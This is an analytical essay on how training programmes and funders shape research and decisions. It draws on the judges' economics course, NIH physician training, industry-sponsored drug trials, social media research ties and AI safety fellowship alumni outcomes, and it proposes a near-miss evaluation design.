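In *Ideas Have Consequences* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), Ash, Chen and Naidu estimated how the course affected the judges' opinions, votes and sentences. The detailed estimates are in the paper's 2024 manuscript.

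Manne's centre invited every federal judge to apply and took them first come, first served, to avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges his donors had targeted. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, and judges who applied late had to wait for a later session. The organisers therefore did not pick judges who already agreed with them, and the year a judge attended depended partly on luck. But judges still decided whether to apply, and applicants were somewhat more likely to be Republican appointees.

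Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Because other things were changing too, they subtracted the change over the same period among judges on the same court who attended in other years. Suppose a judge sided against a government agency in 50% of cases before the course and 65% after it, while the comparison judges went from 50% to 55%. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so attending the course did not change the mix of cases a judge received.

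Ash and colleagues left judges who never attended the course out of the main comparison, because their decisions were already following a different trend. This makes the comparison fairer but limits it to the first few years, because the judges used for comparison later took the course themselves, and their decisions then no longer showed what an untrained judge would have done.

### What the judges did differently

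Ash and colleagues measured economic language by how closely an opinion's wording resembled a list of terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Within six years of the course, judges' use of this language rose by about 0.36 standard deviations, roughly a third of the typical spread between opinions. Before 1987, when these ideas were less familiar to lawyers, the rise was 0.47. Over whole careers the rise was close to zero, though another measure of economic language showed a small lasting increase. The judges used more economic concepts but no more statistical terms.

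The course raised the chance of a vote against the main labour and environmental agencies by about 16 percentage points, with little sign of fading. There are several reasons to doubt the size of this effect:

- Judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended, perhaps because those who were losing patience with regulators were also signing up. The shift disappears in some versions of the analysis, including one that allows each judge a separate trend.
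- The main estimate gives each judge equal weight in each year. When every vote counts equally, the effect vanishes.
- Judges in the full sample voted against these agencies 87% of the time, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points. The estimate is relative to colleagues, whose rate may have fallen, but it is still hard to take literally.

However, the effect still holds, at about 10 points, when the comparison includes judges who never attended, while the effect on economic language does not.

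In data on criminal sentences from 1992 to 2003, trial judges were 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison after the course, compared with an overall rate of 44%. Sentences also grew about 20% longer, although this estimate is less stable. The increase in the likelihood of prison was 8 points for non-drug crimes. For drug crimes it was smaller and possibly due to chance, which fits Friedman's argument to the judges for legalising drugs. The judges barely discussed criminal law on the course, so their harsher sentences may have come from applying a general idea, that tougher penalties deter crime.

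The abstract of Ash, Chen and Naidu's 2022 working paper also reported more lenient decisions in antitrust cases, which concern monopolies and price-fixing, and more conservative rulings on economic matters generally. The 2026 abstract includes neither finding. In the 2024 manuscript, the antitrust estimates rested on about 100 cases in the years around attendance and were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Conservative rulings rose by 30 points within six years but by only 5 over whole careers, and the smaller rise could be chance.

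### Does a longer programme do more?

The NIH study has some direct evidence on length of stay. Of the attendees, 1,321 stayed for exactly two years and 596 for three or more. Compared with similar doctors who did not attend, those who stayed two years published 49% more papers, received 42% more citations and were 17 percentage points more likely to have a first job in research. Those who stayed three or more years published 106% more papers, received 153% more citations and were 26 points more likely to have a first job in research.

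These figures do not show what a third year would have done for someone who left after two. Two years met the military obligation, so staying on was a choice, and by then mentors had a good idea of which associates were worth keeping. The doctors who stayed were probably the ones who would have done best anyway. The same problem would affect a comparison between MATS fellows who extend their fellowship, with their mentors' endorsement, and those who don't.

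Only 12 associates left within a year. Their results look much like those of doctors who never attended, but the group is too small for a useful estimate. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on programmes shorter than two years, even though, according to NBER, the researchers cautiously suggest that "short, intensive programs" of this kind could steer young people towards research.

The judges' course is much shorter, at two weeks, but some judges received more than the course. Manne's centre mailed them material, invited them to later events, and ran advanced courses for those who had taken the basic one. Ash and colleagues accept that these later courses may explain part of the effect.

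A 12-week fellowship is between the two programmes in length, but we can't estimate its effect by interpolating between theirs, because one study measured judges' decisions and the other measured research careers. The judges learned concepts but not statistics, which hints that a few weeks can change how people frame a problem more easily than it can teach them a new technical skill. A fellowship of a few months might therefore do more to change fellows' views of which questions matter than to train experimentalists from scratch. This is a guess from one study of judges, who had no reason to run a regression.

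### Imprinting and its rivals

Azoulay and colleagues interpret their results as imprinting, the lasting effect of an early training place on how someone works. Sociologists describe a sensitive period in which people pick up skills, contacts and assumptions from the place they are in and keep them after they leave. The imprint lasts best when people are later free to act on it and work with colleagues who share it.

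During training, the NIH doctors published about 156% more basic science papers than similar doctors elsewhere, and they still published 120% more over the decades that followed. Their lead in total papers stayed fairly steady throughout their careers.

Interviewers might have selected applicants who were already drawn to the laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues find it implausible that interviewers could detect a talent for one style of research in people who had done almost none. But interest is easier to detect than talent, and the cards record only which institutes and tracks a doctor applied to. Doctors on the clinical track moved towards basic science about as much as those on the research track. This counts against selection as the explanation, because the clinical track should have appealed more to people who wanted to treat patients.

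**Prestige.** Having the NIH's name on a CV may have helped the doctors' careers. Azoulay and colleagues reply that doctors who stayed for three years did much better than those who stayed for two, although a third year would hardly impress employers more. This argument is weak if, as seems likely, the third-year doctors were stronger to begin with. A better reply is that prestige alone would not obviously change the style of someone's papers, though it might if it helped doctors get posts that required laboratory work.

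Associates met many of the people who would later run American medicine. The programme does not seem to have worked mainly through joint projects, since 12.4% of associates' later papers had a co-author they had met in training, compared with 13.3% for the other doctors. But contacts also help people hear about jobs, get references and sit on committees, which author lists don't show.

Contacts may matter more for the judges. After attending, Republican-appointed judges were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' network, and to be promoted to a higher court. Judges who had ever attended also hired more clerks from George Mason University's law school, where Manne's centre had moved. Clerks often help to draft opinions, so a judge's language could change because a clerk was writing it.

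The judges also make it harder to explain changes in direction by imprinting. Many were late in their careers, and some were over 60, well past any sensitive period. If their decisions changed, early training is not necessary, at least for people who only have to decide familiar questions in a new way. The change in the judges' language seems to have faded, while the doctors' style lasted for decades, which would fit a special role for early training. But the judges' change may only appear to have faded because the comparison group was changing too, as colleagues later took the same course and other lawyers learned the same ideas.

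### How far this applies to research fellowships

The NIH's results probably overstate what a similar programme would do today, because the war made its applicants unusual. By some recollections, up to 80% of eligible young men applied in 1971, including many with no plan to do research. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship are usually already interested in the subject, so more of them would have entered the field anyway.

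The draft also brought many of the country's strongest young doctors to one campus for a few years, where they lived and worked among established scientists. Azoulay and colleagues think it mattered that the cohorts were large, that most associates were doing serious research for the first time, and that they had to develop their own ideas. MATS also brings mostly inexperienced fellows together in shared housing, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's fellows choose among their mentors' projects, so they have less need to develop their own ideas. Nobody knows which of these features caused the programme's effects. Azoulay and colleagues recommend that programmes with more applicants than places plan an evaluation from the start, as medical researchers do with randomised trials.

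Judges had jobs for life and a steady supply of cases, so they could use a new idea the week they got home. A researcher who learns to see a subject differently still needs an answerable question, money and an employer who wants the answer. The NIH doctors had good prospects of getting all three. The number of teachers at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005, and academic posts left the doctors free to choose their own research. That growth also makes it less likely that they displaced equally good people. A fellow who leaves a 12-week programme for a company may have to work on what the company needs, regardless of what the fellowship taught.

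The judges' course is more useful as evidence about funders. Choosing the subject and the lecturers appears to have been enough to make judges harder on regulators. The companies and foundations that paid for the course did not choose the judges, assign their cases or employ them afterwards, and the lecturers did not have to say anything that most economists would reject. Donors did not necessarily get what they paid for, however. Manne recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that emphasised antitrust, and collecting it from ten of them within weeks, but antitrust is the subject on which the evidence of any effect is weakest.

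## What industry money does to research topics and findings

A drug company that pays for a trial of its own drug has a much more direct interest in the outcome than the companies that helped pay for the judges' economics course had in the judges' decisions. Medicine has the best evidence on how this kind of funding affects research, because thousands of trials address much the same question and researchers can sort them by funder.

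Company money could change the results of studies, so that a sponsored trial makes a drug look better than an independent trial would. It could also change which questions researchers ask, and the literature would then be lopsided even if every sponsored study were accurate. The effect on questions is closer to what a fellowship might do, since a few months at a company could change what people study without making their work less accurate.

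### Sponsored trials and favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is the standard review of how industry funding affects results. It was published by Cochrane, an international organisation that summarises medical evidence, and draws on 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Lundh and colleagues pooled the comparisons as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies that favoured the product divided by the share of other studies that did.

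Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. For example, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. That ratio comes from 25 papers, which covered almost 3,000 studies according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach overall conclusions that favored the product, based on 29 papers.

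The margins of error, 1.17 to 1.37 for results and 1.19 to 1.51 for conclusions, make chance an unlikely explanation. Lundh and colleagues still rated the evidence as only moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Conclusions leave more room for enthusiasm than results do, and the two agreed less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83). The review provides little evidence on side effects, because only four papers compared them and the margin of error runs from 0.64 to 2.93.

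More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry sponsors. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone had paid for, and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The first rate is only 1.15 times the second, although the paper reports the difference as an odds ratio of 2.9, which looks far larger than Cochrane's figures. Heavily cited trials are also unusual, because striking successes attract citations whoever paid for them.

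These comparisons mix many different drugs. If companies fund drugs that really are better, their trials should have more favorable results even if nobody has done anything wrong.

### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that had tested the same set of drugs against each other. The main analysis used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

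When the maker or marketer of another antidepressant, paroxetine, was involved in placebo-controlled trials, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points.

Across all the drugs, a company's sponsorship made its drug look 49% more effective. In Oostrom's units, sponsorship added 0.17 to an average lead of 0.35 over the weakest drug or placebo in the trial. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors, and the 49% estimate accounts for both.

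Most of the sponsorship effect seems to come from trials that no journal published. Oostrom had data on 77 of these. Sponsored trials were much more likely to reach a journal if their results favored the sponsor's drug, while the result mattered less for other trials. Adding each of the 77 to the comparison once cut the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more must exist, because Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of a set of 163 preregistered trials. If there were three hidden trials for every one in the sample, and they resembled the known unpublished ones, the effect would shrink by about 90%. Oostrom says this last figure depends on strong assumptions.

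Company documents released in lawsuits show the same thing. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, described to the National Academies 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain. Seven were never published. Some of the others were published with a statistically significant outcome in place of the one the researchers had planned to measure.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect was smaller after the rule took effect, and smaller for registered trials than for others, although other reporting rules became stricter at about the same time. AI research has no comparable rule, so outsiders cannot count the projects that a company's fellows start and then drop.

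### Which questions companies pay for

A scoping review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues surveyed 36 articles on how companies affect research agendas, without pooling their results. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the findings. Nineteen of the articles showed that industry tends to favour questions about products companies can sell. Food companies, for instance, typically paid for research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets.

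Another seven articles analysed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents describe plans to steer whole fields towards topics that would support the companies' policies and protect them from lawsuits. The remaining ten articles asked researchers about their experience. Those who took industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers' opinions on whether industry should shape research agendas mostly matched whether they accepted its money.

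Tobacco provides the clearest case. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to Bero, none of its peer-reviewed projects focused on second-hand smoke. They studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air. Bero calls this "distracting research", though any single study may be sound. The centre also paid for studies of second-hand smoke, but those bypassed peer review and were used in court cases.

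*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of a set of projects with food-industry sponsors were about lack of exercise, and only 10% about highly processed foods. This is limited evidence that sponsors influence research topics, because only two funders, Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars, had published enough detail for Fabbri and colleagues to analyse. We would also need to know how much independent obesity research is about exercise to tell whether 40% is unusually high.

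Most of the nineteen studies of topics are snapshots, so they cannot show whether the money changed what researchers studied or went to researchers who already studied those topics. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that studies of universities disagree on whether ties to industry have skewed academic agendas. Many of these studies rely on surveys, and researchers may not notice an outside influence on their own choices. The internal documents are better evidence, but mainly of what companies intended.

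Foundations also draw research towards their interests. Warren Weaver's Rockefeller grants, for example, drew chemists and physicists into biology. But some findings can cost a company money, whereas the Rockefeller Foundation stood to lose nothing if a theory of proteins turned out to be wrong.

James Evans argued that working with companies should lead academics to explore more widely, because universities reward scientists for refining existing theory and companies don't much care about theory. He tested this on research about *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small relative of the mustard plant that biologists use as a standard test species, combining fieldwork and archives with data on every article that mentioned it. The data strongly supported his argument. They gave more modest support to the opposite prediction for government money, that it would make scientists more inclined to confirm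 what they already believed. AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarises a 2006 version of the study.

Evans writes that industry sponsorship leads science "to know less about more". That may suit a young field that needs people to try many things, but a field with many scattered results may need theory more. Researchers who explore widely also may not be choosing their topics freely, since a biologist could study a string of new genes that all happen to interest a seed company.

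### How much AI research companies do

In AI, companies have become major producers of research as well as sponsors. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. It hired 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes companies' lead to their better access to data, computing power and skilled people. Universities and companies had divided the work for decades, but a small number of firms have begun to end this division.

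Newer counts show that companies' share of AI papers has fallen from its peak. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracked empirical papers at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with an industry author had dropped noticeably since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) counted papers with industry funding, a much smaller group. Their share of AI conference papers rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies were still the main funders.

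Industry's share of AI papers depends heavily on what a study counts. Some studies count a paper with one company author and five university authors as an industry paper. Such joint papers have become more common since about 2017, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) covers only foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. It attributes 1,425 papers to 163 industry institutions, about 22% of the total, and 4,851 to 611 academic ones. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university.

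Counts of models look quite different from counts of papers. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* finds that industry now makes over 90% of notable AI models. The computing power behind these models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The most capable systems are also the least transparent, because their makers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes.

Academics can become more dependent on companies even while industry's share of papers falls. An academic who pays for a study with a government grant may still need a company's model for it, and that would not appear as industry money in any funding statement. The share may also be falling because companies are publishing less of what they learn, or only because universities are publishing more.

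### Company ties in research on social media

Social media research is a useful comparison for AI safety because in both fields a few companies own what researchers want to study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for ties between the articles' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted an article as tied if at least one author had received money from one of these companies, worked for it, or collaborated with its employees within the three to five years that the journal's disclosure rules cover.

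The study found industry ties behind 49% of the articles, although only 20% disclosed any. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties. Most authors had no ties, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of company support. The academics with ties were prominent. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, as did about a third of the academics who edited the articles for the journals.

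The 49% figure does not mean that companies paid for half of the research, because the most common kind of tie was past collaboration. But the search missed many ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Ties are hard to avoid in this field, and the paper's own declarations include a 2018 Meta grant and a research centre that has received money from Microsoft.

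Bak-Coleman and colleagues grouped the articles into five clusters by the sources they cited. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the articles in each cluster would have had them. This was roughly true of three clusters (mental health, political behaviour and social networks). Ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common in research on "platform dynamics". The misinformation articles leaned towards experiments on people sharing false headlines, which focus attention on users. Research on platform dynamics is more likely to trace harm to the platforms themselves.

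We would expect this pattern if companies were drawing attention away from their products, but also if they just funded academics who already studied users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations. The difference may not matter much for a field's overall direction, because funding only researchers whose interests already suit the companies would skew the literature even if nobody changed their mind.

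### Arguments in defence of company money

Industry-funded studies may favour their sponsors because companies have the money and experience to design better studies. In drug trials, Cochrane found that sponsored studies more often had adequate blinding (a ratio of 1.25) but did about as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and selective reporting. Good blinding should protect a trial against wishful thinking, though, so it is an odd explanation for results that favour the sponsor. Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16, after allowing for differences in dose, length, size and type of patient. The design features in Oostrom's data accounted for about 4% of the effect, although the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%. Features that nobody recorded, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could explain more.

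AI companies' papers have improved too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* checked whether papers documented seven things that help others repeat the work. Academic papers used to do better than industry ones, but lately industry papers have more often done better. Companies' share of papers was falling at the same time, so they may have stopped publishing their less careful work. Good documentation lets outsiders check published papers, but the drug trials suggest that unpublished work may be the bigger problem.

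Another defence is that companies choose promising topics. Oostrom found this to be partly true for drugs, but it leaves the 49% unexplained. In AI, papers with Big Tech funding attract more citations than others. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study that found industrial teams' papers were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of their field. Citations are a doubtful measure of promise, though, because well-known companies' papers get publicity and their researchers have better equipment. In social media research, articles with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the rest. But articles in the misinformation cluster, where ties were most common, received half as many citations on average as those in platform dynamics. If citations do measure promise, companies were not favouring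 the more promising of these two topics.

The argument that researchers need companies for access is harder to answer, because some research would not happen without company staff or permission. The Mellon Institute's fellows could try out ideas in a working factory. Only a social media company can run an experiment across its whole platform, and only an AI company can study its unreleased models.

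However, researchers with inside access to companies don't necessarily use it to study awkward questions. Research on platform dynamics should benefit most from such access, yet that cluster had the fewest company ties. Companies may have done such studies and kept them private, which would help their products but not the field. The argument about access is also weaker for fellows than for employees, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows mostly work without it.

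### Paying for a study and training a researcher

Evidence about sponsorship is only indirect evidence about fellowships, because it concerns who paid for a study, not who trained the researcher. A professor with no other link to a company can take its money for a single paper. A former company fellow can spend the next ten years at a university on government grants, and a review like Cochrane's would class every paper from those years as independent. When an Anthropic fellow writes a paper on one of the company's proposed projects, the company is both paying for the study and training its author.

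Sponsorship and training probably influence research in different ways. Oostrom's results suggest that sponsorship bias comes largely from decisions about individual studies, above all whether to publish them, and those decisions end with the contract. Training more likely works by imprinting, as it seems to have done with the NIH's young doctors, so its effect could be small in any one paper but last for a career. Disclosure rules would miss that effect because they look back only a few years. *Nature*'s cover the past three, so a researcher who finished a company fellowship in 2026 would no longer have to declare it by 2030.

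None of these studies measures the effect of early training by a company. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a qualitative study based on researchers' own accounts, comes closest. It examines the short- and long-term consequences of taking alcohol-industry funding early in a career. It also notes that little research exists on how scientists decide whether to seek such money, partly because the subject is sensitive. Researchers' accounts can show how an early grant might lead to later ones, but not what the same people would have studied without it. A grant also differs from months of supervision by a company's staff. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted company fellowships but grouped them with other ties, so their figures don't show whether former fellows differ from grant recipients.

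A proper test would follow a company's fellows and its rejected applicants for several years after the money stopped. It would record what each person studied and how often they published findings the company would not have liked. Anthropic alone has enough former fellows and rejected applicants to start such a study. But only the companies know who applied and how mentors rated them, so an outside researcher would need the company's permission.

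## Alumni surveys and counts from AI safety fellowships

AI safety fellowships have records of everyone who applies, but nearly everything they publish is about the people they accepted. Most of it comes from voluntary alumni surveys. Outsiders have also counted fellows' LinkedIn profiles and estimated how many researchers one small programme brought into the field. These sources give a fair idea of where alumni went, but a much less reliable idea of whether the fellowships affected where they went, because none includes a comparison with rejected applicants.

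### MATS's surveys of its alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 78% were working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) or control (limiting the harm if they don't). That includes 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research.

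The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported working on alignment. The true share would be 36% if none of the 85 who didn't answer were working on it, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share was probably below the 78% found among respondents.

The 78% may also include people who wanted a job and couldn't find one. One respondent had been applying for AI safety posts for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants. Among all respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer.

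MATS also reported that 78% of respondents thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not exist if they hadn't taken part in the programme. Only 68% of the 72 respondents, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to that group, which would make it about 38 people. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The 78% also combines "possibly" with "probably", and a fellow who would have written a different paper elsewhere could truthfully have given either answer.

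Some alumni thought MATS had done them harm. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in an engineering job. Another came away feeling out of place in the field and less interested in it. A third, who would probably never have gone into technical research without MATS, wasn't sure the change was for the better, although any count of new researchers would include that person as a success.

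### Would fellows have come without pay?

MATS paid $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who reviewed 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), thinks this may be the most important finding in the MATS report. In this view, people who would do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

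That inference is reasonable, but someone might also work unpaid for a few months because good mentors and colleagues are hard to find elsewhere, in which case the fellowship is very valuable to them. Among alumni, 82% described their peers, and 72% their mentors, as the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. MATS also provided housing and food, which made going without a stipend less of a sacrifice.

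The answers suggest that nearly a third of these fellows would have joined MATS without a stipend, while the rest needed at least some money. But MATS asked only people who had accepted a place. The survey misses anyone who turned MATS down because the stipend would not support a family, and any experienced engineer who never thought of applying. MATS has since raised the stipend from $15,000 in summer 2026 to $19,200 for the 12 weeks of summer 2027. Its records of who applied before and after the increase would be better evidence on whether pay matters than alumni's memories of what they would have accepted.

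### A later survey with some loose ends

Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in 2026 that the organisation was updating its impact analysis, and he quoted the 2024 figures in the meantime. Newer numbers appear on an unsigned web page that looks like a working document from a review of MATS admissions. According to this page, MATS received 123 responses to a survey in the third quarter of 2025, from cohorts up to the eighth. The page gives no response rate. Its analysts warn that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treat the results as an upper bound.

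Of the 106 respondents who could be matched to application records, about 64% had published something since MATS. The share was roughly 77% for those whose latest cohort was the seventh or earlier and 36% for the eighth, as we would expect if papers take a year or more to appear.

In the analysts' table, 32 respondents credited MATS with research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Skills came first, though by too little to mean much. The analysts nevertheless write that alumni mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV and mentioned skills less often. The page also has a "frontier lab" column but doesn't define the term, so the column can't show how many alumni work for AI companies.

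MATS said in its call for the summer 2026 cohort that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. Elsewhere, it reports a figure of 75% for everyone who took part before 2026. The 80% and 75% figures are close enough to be consistent, since recent fellows have had less time to find work.

### Counting LinkedIn profiles

Christopher Clay avoided the problem of response rates in *Where do AI safety fellows go?* by going through 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former fellows at nine programmes that could lead directly to a job.

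| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Four smaller programmes | 116 | 20.7% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

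In total, 139 people had done at least one other fellowship. The rows add up to more than the totals, presumably because some people appear under two of the nine programmes. People who do several tend to do ERA early and MATS late, although both are hard to get into. Clay found it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme. One commenter compared this to students doing several internships and thought it did no harm.

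This overlap makes the programmes' own figures harder to add up. Suppose someone does an ERA fellowship, then MATS, and then gets a research job. Both programmes can count that job, so adding their figures would give two placements for one new researcher. The real overlap is probably larger than the table shows, because people are less likely to list their more junior programmes.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. This agrees with MATS's own figure, but Clay made the estimate quickly, relying partly on AI tools and partly on subjective judgement about which jobs counted, and described it as only a rough indication. Clay also estimated that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field may have removed the fellowship from their profiles, which would raise the estimate, but some senior people may have removed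 it too, which would lower it.

Thomas-Walters dates Clay's post to January 2024, but that can't be right. MATS's 2024 survey implies about 157 alumni up to summer 2023. Even with a fifth cohort of about 60 under way, Clay would have had to find practically every MATS fellow on LinkedIn to reach the post's count of 218. A commenter on the post compares that count with the 446 fellows in MATS's call for summer 2026, which fits Clay's estimate of the coverage. The post more likely dates from late 2025 or early 2026. The date matters a little because Clay asked for help in working out how many fellows would have entered the field anyway, and Thomas-Walters notes that nobody seems to have taken up the question. If the later date is right, people have had months rather than years to do so.

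### An outside estimate for AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in AI safety into teams, gives each team a mentor, and has them work on a project for several weeks. Its organisers paid the consultancy Arb Research to estimate its impact. Arb's Holton and Yagudin looked for researchers who would not have joined the field without the camp, and their estimate was much lower than the usual success rates.

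Only 24 people, about a tenth of the camp's participants, answered the survey. Of these, 71% were working on AI safety or had a side project in it, about the same share as MATS reports. But only four (17%) thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them started, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

Because the response rate was low, Holton and Yagudin also checked the publication records of 101 participants from three camps. Twenty-one had no AI-related publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project. Eight of those, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field. Holton and Yagudin's final estimate was 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

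The 71% figure includes all alumni in the field, while the 8% figure includes only those the programme moved there. The lower figure is still uncertain because, without a comparison group, the assessors had to judge who would have made the switch anyway. Eight people is a small number, and some participants may have joined the field without publishing. The estimate also ignores displacement. Arb's directors had attended the camp, although Sam Holton did the work independently and had expected to find almost no real career changes.

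If the camp has 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, it spends between $6,000 and $60,000 per new researcher. Holton and Yagudin compared this with about $53,000 for a year of individual training grants from another AI safety fund. The comparison overstates the camp's value for money, because a new researcher from the camp is usually at an earlier stage than someone finishing a year on such a grant. Nobody has published a similar estimate for MATS, whose 12-week programme costs more per fellow and probably attracts people who are further along.

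### An audit of 17 programmes

Thomas-Walters came to AI safety from outside and had no stake in any of the programmes, which included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, ERA, Astra and the Anthropic Fellows Program. An AI system did the first search for each programme's claims, and Thomas-Walters then checked every figure against the live page.

| What programmes could publish | How many of the 17 do |
|---|---|
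| A comparison with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Outcome measures they chose before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Less careful documents tended to give more impressive percentages. LASR Labs mentions only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, claims that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define such roles or give the number of graduates.

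Other programmes don't publish the share of their alumni who work on AI safety. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has twelve testimonials and a list of 27 alumni who work on risks from advanced AI. ERA has had more than 200 fellows, so the list accounts for about one in eight, and the true share could be anywhere above that. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. Outsiders can check a claim like this, but it covers work done with the programme's help and is weak evidence about fellows' later careers.

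Thomas-Walters also suggests that the programmes with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. But MATS, which Kidd describes as the richest of these programmes, was among the most open. Kidd thinks the camp needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had no strong reason to pay for one. If so, funders are part of the problem, because they gave at least $70 million to such programmes without asking for published evidence.

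An audit of publications misses any evaluation that a programme has kept private. ML4Good, another training programme, responded by publishing an impact assessment it had written earlier for a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but still no comparison group. Other programmes may have similar documents that only their funders have read.

### The proposed study of near misses

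Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows who scored just above the admission cutoff with applicants who scored just below it, using regression discontinuity if the sample is large enough. Programmes already have the application scores. The main outcome would be whether each person was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, and the second would be whether they had published. Both can be checked from public information, so the study would not need a survey.

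The method depends on scores near the cutoff being partly luck, and there is some evidence that they are. In one exercise, a senior researcher rated 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale and, looking back later, typically changed the rating by more than a point. The two who turned out best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Consent is the first practical problem. Applicants gave programmes their details to get a place, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme would need either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification, and that the analysts should not see names or report on individuals. Asking past applicants for consent could distort the results, because those who left the field after a rejection may be the least likely to agree. For future rounds, a tick box on the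 application form would be enough.

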